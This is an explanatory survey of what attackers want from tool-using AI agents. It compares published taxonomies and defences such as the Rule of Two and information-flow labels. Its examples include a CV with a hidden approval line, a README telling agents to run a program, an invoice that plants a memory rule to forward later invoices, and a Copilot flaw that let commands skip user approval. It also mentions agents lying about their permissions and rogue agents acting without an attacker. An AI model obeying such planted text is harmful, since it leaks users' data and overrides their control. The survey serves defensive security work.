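# Attacker goals against tool-using AI agents: data exfiltration, privilege escalation and persistent state corruption

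## How an agent with tools can be made to serve an outsider

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, reads the results and repeats until a task is done. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "send email" or "run command", and it usually connects to an outside service such as a mailbox, calendar or cloud account. The agent uses these services with the authority of the person or company it works for. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, which can include prompt injections, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker may use prompt injection to extract private data, to act with permissions he does not have, or to leave behind a change that affects the agent's later work.

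One example is a hypothetical office assistant that works for a single employee of a company. It can read and send the employee's mail, and it can see and edit a shared calendar that also receives invitations from outside the company. It can use a web browser and has access to a private code repository and a file drive with contracts and spreadsheets. It also has a memory, which consists of short notes it writes about the employee's preferences and past work. The surrounding software adds these notes to the model's context in later sessions.

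### The agent loop

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to arrange a meeting with a supplier. The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it chooses its next step. It includes the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes from memory, and the employee's request. The model then produces either a reply to the employee or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name. The software runs the search, adds the emails it finds to the context, and sends the context back to the model. The model may then call tools to check the calendar and send an invitation. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool call.

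*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt and adds to the end of it, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. An attacker therefore needs to get hostile text into the conversation only once. An email that the agent opened at the third step is still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the software has meanwhile condensed a long conversation into a summary.

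*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent's loop into notation. At step *t*, the model *m* turns the context *C*ₜ into an output *O*ₜ = *m*(*C*ₜ). A processing function then runs any tool calls in *O*ₜ and builds the next context, *C*ₜ₊₁. The model keeps nothing between calls, so *C*ₜ holds everything its choice depends on. An attacker who can write into part of the context replaces *C*ₜ with a poisoned version *C*′ₜ, and exploits the model if *m*(*C*′ₜ) differs from *m*(*C*ₜ). Someone who controls part of what the model reads can thus change its output, and can also change the course of the agent's execution, because each output helps to build the next context.

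### Why outside text can work as an instruction

In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model as its user. In indirect prompt injection, he places the instruction in something the agent will read while it works for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in his CV telling it to approve him for interview.

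Web developers know a similar problem from databases, where a visitor could type a database command into a form field and the database would run it. A parameterised query prevents this by marking which part is the command and which part is a value, and the database engine never executes the value. Language models have no equivalent. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and at that level a command and a quotation are the same sort of thing. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way the database attack can be. NIST, the US standards institute, describes what it calls agent hijacking as the same kind of problem, in which a system lacks a clear separation between trusted internal instructions and untrusted external data.

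Developers mark each stretch of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and train the model to give some roles more weight than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then gave it text whose style and label disagreed, style outweighed the label. In three of the models, text that read like a user's request but was labelled as tool output still registered as user text, with a probability of roughly 79 to 88 percent.

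The same measurement predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (here the share of attempts in which data leaked) rose from 2 percent where the confusion was weakest to 70 percent where it was strongest. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues took the measurement before the model generated any tokens, so it did not depend on the model's output.

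How often a planted instruction works depends on the attack and the model. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injection in a web page and asked agents to summarise the page, all but one of the models uploaded the secret file in 0 to 2 percent of attempts, and the other did so in 26 percent. A stronger attack from the same paper succeeded in 56 to 70 percent. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist mostly by recognising attacks that resemble their training examples, which would account for the gap. Nobody can promise a rate of zero, because the agent receives its instructions and the page in a single stream of text.

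Not every instruction in outside text is an attack. Taken literally, the inequality in Bazinska and colleagues' notation is far too broad, because an honest email also changes what the model does next. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website. The page says to bake at a certain temperature, and the agent should follow that instruction even though it comes from a stranger. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the task the user set.

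The second condition is harder to apply than it looks. In another of the paper's examples, the recipe page also names the payment card to use. Paying for the ingredients serves the task, so under the two conditions no injection has occurred. The payment also passes the source check in the paper's general formula for a secure action. Yet the paper's prose reasonably calls it a violation, because only the user should choose the card. Most attacks in the literature are clearer, such as sending a user's files to a stranger when the user asked for a summary, but a defence that has to decide automatically will also meet borderline cases like this one.

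The term prompt injection dates from 2022, when people usually assumed that the attacker was also the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption and introduced indirect prompt injection. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could control Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, when it read the page for a user. They had to build synthetic applications to demonstrate much of the rest. The paper lists attacks on assistants that read mail, open personal data and send messages accordingly as something that "could be possible". It also lists persistence, in which an attacker keeps control across sessions by getting the injection copied into the model's memory. The paper is long out of date as evidence about present systems, but its account of what an attacker could want is much less dated.

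### Borrowed authority

A misled agent can do more than give a bad answer because it acts with credentials that a user or company has lent it. In many systems, these credentials are OAuth tokens, which let one program use an account on another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out how little such a token specifies. A permission such as "email.send" lets the agent send email but does not restrict the task, recipient or content. If the office assistant forwards a contract to a stranger, the mail service receives a valid request from a valid account, just as it does when the assistant writes to the supplier.

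Often the service cannot tell that an agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that impersonate their users, for instance by operating a website through a browser, and recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated authority and the agent using it. Such a token would make it much easier to reconstruct afterwards who did what, but it would not stop the contract from being forwarded, because it would correctly identify both the user and the agent.

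Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory, where it recorded statistics on its own use and where the company kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

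Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and itself, and could not state which one it was using for which file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the customer would then have had to give it a capability for that file, which he did not have.

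The office assistant resembles the compiler in that it holds the employee's rights and takes in both the employee's requests and text from everyone who writes to the employee. Hardy's colleagues could change the compiler so that it declared whose authority it was using, but a language model has no line of code where that change could be made, because the same prediction that produces everything else also determines whether a sentence counts as the user's wish. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. This assumption sets an upper bound on the damage, and it is useful because the bound depends on what the agent can reach and hardly at all on how cleverly the attacker words an email.

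Authors use Hardy's term, "confused deputy", differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to any agent manipulated by injected content into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. Siu and colleagues reserve it for cases where a user asks an agent for something the user is not allowed to see, such as an employee who gets the whole company's salaries from an assistant with access to the personnel database. The narrower use is closer to Hardy's story, in which the culprit was a paying customer, but the broader one is more useful for indirect injection because it covers an outsider who never speaks to the agent.

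### Vector, technique and goal

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey, describes a coding assistant whose user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. The agent picks a project whose README, the introductory notes that come with most software, contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a certain program. The README is the vector, the way the instruction reaches the agent. The technique is how the attacker words the instruction, here as a bare command. The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve, which is to run their own program on the user's machine. The attacker could pursue the same goal through a calendar invitation, or use the README to ask for a file of passwords instead. Greshake and colleagues classified attacks by threat rather than technique because they expected that classification to last as techniques and models changed.

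Data exfiltration means moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it. For example, the office assistant could email a contract from the drive to an address the attacker owns.

Privilege escalation means getting the agent to perform an action with rights that the attacker does not hold. The agent sometimes gains new rights in the process, but its rights may also stay the same. For example, an outsider who cannot edit a company's code can get the assistant to edit it using rights the assistant already has. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed privilege escalation among the new risks of agentic AI when it announced joint guidance with five other government agencies in May.

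Persistent state corruption means changing something the agent keeps and will use again, such as its memory, its settings, an instruction file or a document in a search index. For example, a hostile email might cause the assistant to save a false note in its memory that lists the attacker's address as the accounts department's. The damage comes weeks later, when the employee asks the assistant to send an invoice and it goes to the attacker, even though the email is no longer in the assistant's context.

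These goals overlap. On a strict reading, nearly every exfiltration includes an escalation, because the attacker had no right to access the data. A false note planted in the agent's stored state is often preparation for a later theft. It helps to label each case by the attacker's ultimate goal. Published lists add other goals, such as fraud and denial of service, and differ in where they draw the boundaries.

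### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work can establish which routes lead from outside text to a harmful action, but not how often a model takes them. A demonstration on a real product shows that one route worked on one version of it, for researchers who were looking for a weakness, but doesn't measure how often the route works. Controlled experiments do measure rates for the models, tasks and attacks tested, though a low rate may only mean that the attacks were weak or that each was tried once (NIST notes that repeated attempts may yield more realistic results). Some questions are beyond an experiment's scope. For example, Bazinska and colleagues test one model call at a time, and say that this cannot show how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model. Only field observation can show what attackers actually attempt, and there is still little of it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt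 injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on scans of the public web by Google and the security firm Forcepoint, which found planted instructions, some of them aimed at stealing data, but no sophisticated coordinated campaign. Such scans don't show whether any agent acted on the instructions.

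## Published lists of attacker goals and where they disagree

Researchers and security organisations have published several classifications of attacks on AI agents since 2025. These cover much the same attacks, but some sort them by the attacker's goal and others by the weakness the attack exploits or the security property it violates. The same attack can therefore count as data theft in one list and as memory poisoning in another. The lists also differ on whether privilege escalation and persistence are goals in their own right or steps towards theft, fraud or damage.

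An invented example illustrates the differences. The employee asks the office assistant to summarise an invoice that has arrived in their mailbox. The attacker has added a line to the invoice telling the assistant to save a rule in its memory that it should send a copy of every later invoice to an outside address. The assistant writes a correct summary and saves the rule. Over the following weeks, in sessions that no longer contain the original invoice, it sends a copy of each new invoice to the attacker.

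### Researchers' lists

Dehghantanha and Homayoun number seven goals:

- G1, data exfiltration, includes leaks of the agent's hidden instructions and access keys as well as private documents.
- G2, integrity subversion, means inducing wrong or forbidden outputs and actions.
- G3, privilege escalation, means using the agent's rights to do something the attacker cannot do directly.
- G4, resource abuse, covers attacks that waste computing power or run up bills.
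- G5 is fraud and other financial harm.
- G6, persistence, means lasting control, for example through a poisoned memory or search index.
- G7, supply-chain compromise, means tampering with the models, plugins or datasets from which developers build the agent.

They then group the goals by role. Enablers (G3, G6 and G7) give the attacker more leverage, while outcomes (G1, G4 and G5) are the damage itself. G2 can be either. An attack that escalates privileges to steal data is G3→G1 in their notation, and the invoice attack is G6→G1. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the supply chain as both a goal (G7) and a vector. It fits better as a vector, because an attacker who has tampered with a plugin has gained access but still has to decide what to do with it.

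Bazinska and colleagues strictly separate attack vectors from objectives. Their six objectives are data exfiltration, content injection (such as a phishing link in an answer), manipulation of decisions and behaviour, denial of service, compromise of systems and tools, and bypass of content policy. Privilege escalation appears only as an example within a subcategory of system and tool compromise. Persistence does not appear, and they classify a poisoned memory entry as a vector. They say they left out traditional cybersecurity objectives to concentrate on attacks against language models. Leaving out persistence also suits their method, since they test single model calls, which have no later session.

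They would have to split the invoice attack into two calls, one in which text in the invoice makes the model save a memory and another in which that memory makes it send an email. For such chains, they propose taking the minimum of the separate scores, which they call a lower bound on the overall risk because other chains may also work. But if the scores are success rates, the minimum overstates the chance that this chain succeeds. If the model saves the memory half the time and obeys a saved memory 40 percent of the time, the minimum is 0.4, but the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

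*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists five attacker objectives of equal rank: data exfiltration, code injection, privilege escalation, denial of service and persistence. Persistence also appears in a separate part of the scheme, which sorts attacks by how they spread. There it is a property that an attack can have whatever its objective, alongside "single-shot" and "viral". A flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot shows how easily the categories overlap. A planted instruction could make Copilot change its own settings so that later commands ran without the user's approval. Maloyan and Namiot list the flaw as privilege escalation in one place and call the changed setting persistence in another. Both labels are fair, since the change gave the attacker more power and also lasted.

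Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied an attacker who publishes a tool with malicious code inside it and waits for people to install it. They sort 13 behaviours by the three properties that security engineers traditionally protect:

- Confidentiality: three forms of data exfiltration, the harvesting of credentials and the abuse of credentials.
- Integrity: planting records in the agent's memory or knowledge base, deleting files, deleting database records and downloading outside programs.
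- Availability: hijacking the main processor, hijacking the graphics processor, slowing the tool's responses and encrypting files.

The list omits privilege escalation, probably because the tool inherits the agent's access to files as soon as it runs. It also omits persistence. A planted memory counts as an integrity violation from the moment the tool writes it, and Hu and colleagues' automatic check for this behaviour passes a tool once the attacker's record is in the database, whatever happens afterwards.

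Sorting attacker goals by security property emphasizes what the victim loses, which can obscure what the attacker did. For example, Hu and colleagues put credential abuse under confidentiality, although the harms they describe for it are exhausted quotas, unexpected bills and interrupted service.

### Practitioners' lists

The non-profit OWASP publishes widely used lists of software security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) lists its ten main risks for agents, few of which are attacker goals. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities is a route into the agent, and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication is a design weakness. Cascading Failures describes how damage spreads, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation is a way of getting people to approve harmful actions, and Rogue Agents covers misaligned behaviour that doesn't require an attacker.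 The "goal" in Agent Goal Hijack is the agent's, not the attacker's. The other four risks are Tool Misuse, Identity and Privilege Abuse, Unexpected Code Execution, and Memory and Context Poisoning.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues don't give data exfiltration its own entry. They mention it under Agent Goal Hijack, writing that hidden prompts turned assistants into "silent exfiltration engines". Their example of a supply-chain vulnerability is an attack through GitHub's connection to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Maloyan and Namiot use the term exfiltration for what appears to be the same attack, in which a planted issue report leads the agent to read private data and publish it.

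The first version of Microsoft's list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025), sets out 27 failure modes. It divides them by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents or already exist in other AI systems. The 16 security failures include attacks, such as memory poisoning, and design faults, such as incorrect permissions and insufficient isolation. A separate list of eight effects is closer to a list of attacker goals, although it also covers accidents. It includes denial of service, incorrect decisions and "agent action abuse", in which the attacker adds a purpose to the agent's original one. Data exfiltration is not one of the eight effects and appears in that list only as a further harm that may follow from action abuse.

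After a year of testing deployed agents, the company added seven more failure modes in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes them as follows:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: a component from outside, such as a plugin or prompt template, carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent.
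- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions, and the agent in charge believes it.
- Visual attacks on computer-use agents: the instruction is in what the agent sees on a screen.
- Session context contamination: data planted early in a session biases later steps.
- MCP and plugin abuse: the attacker exploits the protocol that connects the agent to its tools.
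- Capability disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, the structure of its instructions or the conditions under which it asks for approval.

Microsoft added goal hijacking because the first version of its list had not clearly separated how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker then uses it for. Most of the other additions blur this distinction again. Three mainly concern where the hostile text comes from, and inter-agent trust escalation depends on a missing identity check.

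Lists that mix attacker goals with system weaknesses cause few problems for engineers, who can fix a permission but can't stop an attacker from wanting to steal. But these lists are a poor basis for counting how often attackers pursue each goal, because one incident can fall under four or five entries.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that separates tactics (the attacker's reasons for taking a step) from techniques (how the attacker carries it out). MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines 16 tactics, nearly all of them as something the adversary "is trying" to do. They include Exfiltration, Privilege Escalation, Persistence and Impact (disruption, destruction and manipulation). They also include Reconnaissance and Defense Evasion, which attackers rarely pursue for their own sake, so a tactic can be the purpose of one step without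 being the purpose of the whole attack.

The agent entries in ATLAS are recent. In autumn 2025, MITRE worked with Zenity, a security company, on 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. By May 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a wider project, as well as a change to monthly releases. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers lasting changes to an agent's behaviour through its context. Its sub-technique *Memory* fits the invoice almost exactly, since the attacker injects a memory that carries over into later sessions and may contain instructions to leak private conversations. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes persistence through altered tools, which may then exfiltrate data or run commands. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers only placing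 hostile content where an agent's tool will retrieve it, which is a vector rather than a goal.

### Nine dimensions of an injection

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, object to classifying the injected text by itself because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate command, depending on what the user asked for. Siu and colleagues make the same point with their recipe example. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the instruction together with the user's task and the system, including the sources it trusts, the actions available to it and the state it retains.

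The researchers included a dimension only if the others did not already cover it and if changing its category affects which defences work. Nine dimensions met both conditions. Each has two categories, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and the researchers wrote an example of each combination. The table applies the dimensions to the invoice.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | The invoice attack |
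|---|---|---|
| Source label | Sources that the system's policy trusts or distrusts | Untrusted, if the policy distrusts outside mail |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several that work together | One payload |
| Presentation visibility | Text that the user's view shows or hides | Visible, if the line is in ordinary print |
| Instruction interpretability | Text a reviewer can understand at once or must first decode | Directly interpretable |
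| Conditionality | Whether the requested behaviour depends on a stated condition | Unconditional for saving the rule, though the copying waits for another invoice |
| Agent state modification | Whether the attacker wants to change what the agent retains for future tasks | Agent modifying |
| Topic relation | Whether the attack shares the subject of the user's task | On-topic, since both concern invoices |
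| Intended effect | A change in which actions the agent takes, or only in their content | Changed actions, because the agent saves a rule and later sends extra emails |
| Original-task completion | Whether the attacker wants the user's task to succeed | Task preserving |

Agent state modification, intended effect and original-task completion describe the attacker's goal. Chang and colleagues label all three by what the attacker designed the injection to cause, so the labels do not change if the agent refuses. They illustrate agent state modification with an invoice much like the one above. An instruction to save a rule about every invoice modifies the agent's state, but an instruction to send this one invoice to an outsider does not.

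Two examples illustrate differences in intended effect. When a user asks an agent to summarise an invoice, an attacker's instruction could make the agent pay it, or report its total as $50 when it is $500. Paying adds an action, while misreporting changes only the content of the action the user requested. The example for task completion is a report that the user wants to send to a supervisor. The attacker can have the agent send it to the attacker instead of the supervisor, or to both. If both receive it, the user's task is still completed, and the user may notice nothing wrong.

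These dimensions describe the form of the effect but not what the attacker gains. A rule that copies invoices to a thief and a rule that emails an advertisement to every customer would have the same labels on all three. The scheme has no category for theft, fraud or privilege escalation. It is more useful for choosing defences. A system that restricts what untrusted text can cause could stop the invoice from triggering an email straight away. But once the rule is in memory, it may return in a later session as trusted guidance, and the restriction no longer applies. Chang and colleagues also used the dimensions to find that most existing benchmarks cover only a small part of the possible combinations.

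### Where the invoice fits

The next table divides the invoice attack into its two stages. Bryan et al. and Chang et al. discuss similar cases. Most of the other placements follow from the lists' own definitions.

| Classification | Saving the rule | Copying later invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Persistence, an enabler | Data exfiltration, an outcome |
| Bazinska and colleagues | System and tool compromise, with no category for persistence | Data exfiltration, with the memory as vector |
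| Maloyan and Namiot | Persistence | Data exfiltration |
| Hu and colleagues | None for an attack by text alone; the nearest is planting records in memory | None for an attack by text alone; the nearest is exfiltration of files |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Memory and Context Poisoning | No separate entry; the nearest is Agent Goal Hijack |
| Bryan and colleagues | Memory poisoning | Agent action abuse, as an effect |
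| MITRE | Persistence, through the Memory sub-technique | Exfiltration |
| Chang and colleagues | Agent modifying | No category for theft |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun, Maloyan and Namiot, and MITRE all have a named goal or tactic for both stages. The lists also leave unclear whether the invoice attack involves privilege escalation, because they use the term differently. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it, the attack qualifies because the attacker uses the assistant's rights to write to a memory he cannot reach himself. MITRE defines escalation as gaining higher-level permissions, which does not happen here because nobody's permissions change.

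### Are escalation and persistence ends or means?

The broad definition of privilege escalation almost settles the question for that goal. If escalation means using rights that the agent already holds, nearly every harmful injection includes it, and it can hardly be a separate end. Dehghantanha and Homayoun even propose measuring it as a distance. They draw the system as a graph *G* whose arrows show which stage can influence which. *U* is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions. Privilege-escalation distance is the length of the shortest path from one to the other:

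PED = min dist_G(u, π), over all u in *U* and π in Π.

In the office assistant, an email enters the context, the context shapes the model's tool call, and the call writes to memory, so the distance is three. A larger distance should mean more barriers. But every arrow has the same length unless the analyst specifies otherwise, so an approval step that people click through without reading adds as much distance as one they take seriously.

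Under the narrow definition, privilege escalation is a distinct achievement, as in the Copilot case, but MITRE describes it as a means to other goals because attackers often need higher permissions to "follow through on their objectives". Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) similarly describes corrupted memory as a "pivot point" for exfiltrating data.

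An experiment by Bryan and colleagues supports this view. They built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sent it a message that planted a rule in its memory, telling it to forward messages about internal code to an outsider. The attack succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts. In the others, the assistant replied without checking its memory, so the stored rule had no effect. When they changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage checking memory first, the success rate rose above 80 percent. If they had counted a saved rule as success, as Hu and colleagues do for their malicious tools, the first success rate would presumably have been much higher.

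There are also good reasons to treat persistence as a goal in itself. An attacker may want access before deciding how to use it, or may sell it. The victim company suffers a loss as soon as the agent's state changes, because it can no longer rely on the agent's memory and has to clean it. Hu and colleagues similarly count it as damage to integrity when a tool downloads a malicious program, even if the program has not yet run.

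In some attacks, lasting influence is most of what the attacker wants. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button gives the person's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. A single biased answer would be worth little to the company. Its final goal is still sales, but persistence is so central to the plan that it seems wrong to call it just a preliminary step.

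Another weakness of the argument that persistence and escalation are only means is that it also applies to exfiltration. Dehghantanha and Homayoun class exfiltration as an outcome, but their definition includes access keys, which a thief usually steals in order to use. MITRE notes that attackers may take data for its value or to prepare later operations. Microsoft's red team found that capability disclosure, in which an agent leaks a small amount of information about itself, enabled many of the team's most serious attacks. The invoice thief may likewise want the copies so that he can forge a convincing invoice.

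Whether a goal is an enabler or an outcome therefore depends on the attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow for this with G2 and should also allow for it with G1. Persistence and escalation are usually means to another goal, but they still deserve separate categories because an attacker can achieve either without stealing anything and because the repairs differ. For instance, blocking the outside address would stop the invoice copies but leave the rule in memory.

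### Fraud, destruction, denial of service and manipulated answers

Only Dehghantanha and Homayoun list fraud as a main category, and they include unauthorised transactions and writing phishing messages. Fraud often requires very little change in what the agent does. For example, Chang and colleagues point out that a payment the user expects can still go to the wrong account. An attacker can also prepare fraud by planting false bank details in the agent's memory.

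Authors classify destruction differently. Hu and colleagues put deleted files under integrity and encrypted files under availability, although the user loses access either way. Maloyan and Namiot count corrupted projects as denial of service. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have no obvious category for deletion, though integrity subversion is probably the closest. MITRE puts destruction under Impact and adds that such attacks may provide cover for a breach of confidentiality, in which case destruction would be a means to another goal.

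Denial of service can mean wasted computing power, a delayed response or an agent that stops being useful. It can also persist. Bryan and colleagues describe a prompt that changes an agent's instructions so that it rejects every future request, including the next user's. In one of Bazinska and colleagues' tests, a poisoned memory entry is meant to make a personal chatbot talk only about Winnie the Pooh. They class this as denial of service, but others might call it persistent state corruption because the attack relies on a poisoned memory entry.

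Bazinska and colleagues list two objectives that cover manipulated answers. Content injection puts something harmful into the reply, while decision manipulation changes a judgement, as when a company's report leads an investment assistant to recommend the company. Such attacks can succeed without achieving any of the three main goals. If the assistant tells the employee that a $500 invoice is for $50, no data has left the company, the attacker has gained no permissions, and the assistant's memory is unchanged.

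## How the services an agent may reach determine the goals open to an attacker

An attacker can reach a goal only if the agent's services make it possible. An agent that reads web pages but has no private data cannot leak any, even if it follows every planted instruction. Adding a mailbox gives the agent private data and another way to send it out. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison and Meta each published a short rule about which combinations of capabilities to avoid. Researchers in information-flow control, an older branch of computer security, have developed finer rules that apply to individual actions.

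### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry data out. With all three, the agent can read a stranger's instruction, collect the user's data and send it to the stranger. If one is missing, the theft fails because the attacker has nothing to take, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

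An agent's capabilities are easy to overlook. A mailbox is private, but it is also a source of untrusted content because anyone who knows the email address can write to it. A tool can also communicate externally without sending a message. If it can request a web address, load an image or offer the user a link to click, the web address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site.

Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks he lists on commercial products, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. But MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and when they do, no single vendor can block that route for them. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

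### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it and lists three broader properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a narrower test because its third property is external communication alone. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete company files, but cannot contact anyone outside, passes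 Willison's test because it cannot send data out. It fails Meta's because deleting files changes state.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot. A spam message contains instructions for the bot to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer can also restrict C by letting the bot write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Each choice makes the bot less useful. For example, a bot that ignores unknown senders is little help to a sales department, and one without real data can do little as an email assistant.

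An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts on the open internet with A and C, then gains access to internal systems but loses the ability to communicate externally. Hostile text may still be in its context, but the agent can't send data out, which prevents theft. To prevent damage as well, the developer would have to remove the agent's ability to change those internal systems, since C includes changes of state.

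In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers more than theft. He soon objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", even though an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

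Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule less simple than it looks. Changing anything important now requires both B and C, so for harmful actions the rule is that an agent that reads strangers' text must not change anything important without supervision. Developers still have to decide which systems are important, and Meta's post does not discuss whether an agent's own memory is one of them. The post explicitly excludes some lesser harms of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

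### Labels for trust and secrecy

Both rules apply to a whole agent or session. Once the office assistant has read a stranger's email and a confidential contract, both rules treat sending the contract to the company's lawyer the same as sending it to a thief. Information-flow control distinguishes the two by labelling the data and checking the labels before each tool call. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) credits the underlying ideas to Bell and LaPadula (1973) and Denning (1976).

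Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label marks it as public (L) or secret (H). When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H.

The symbol ⊔, called a join, means the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both.

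A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data. Suppose the employee, the lawyer and the finance director may read a contract, while the employee, the finance director and a supplier may read an email. Only the employee and the finance director may read a summary of both, because they are the only people on both lists. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written the data, so the summary's label would include everyone who may have written the contract or the email.

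Because nobody can tell exactly which words in the context influenced a model's output, the output by default inherits the combined label of everything the model received. If the assistant directly reads one email from a stranger, its later decisions in that session count as untrusted.

Two rules then decide whether a tool call may go ahead, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain:

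- Trusted action: the agent may make the call only if it decided to do so in a trusted context.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data *d* to recipients *R* only if every member of *R* may read *d*.

After the assistant has read the thief's email, the trusted-action rule stops it from changing the company's code. The permitted-flow rule lets it send the contract to the lawyer but not to the thief.

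Costa and colleagues point out that permitted flow does not prevent an injection from taking control of the agent. The attacker could still make the assistant send the lawyer an unwanted copy, but the contract would not reach anyone who lacks permission to read it. They also note that trusted action allows secret data to leave if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user wanted this. Kolluri and colleagues require a trusted context for consequential actions in general, but allow a call that sends data if it satisfies either rule.

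*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes that whenever a model reads untrusted data, its privileges should fall to those of the data's source. An employee's assistant that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do without the assistant. This would rule out privilege escalation by definition, but it would also prevent the assistant from carrying out many of the employee's ordinary requests about outside mail.

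Labels follow data that the agent copies or rewrites, but an observer can also learn from the agent's choices. Suppose the assistant accepts a supplier's invitation only if a secret contract is about to expire. The supplier can learn about the contract from the acceptance, even though the acceptance contains none of the contract's words. Costa and colleagues do not cover these implicit flows. A rule strict enough to stop them would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

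### What each goal requires

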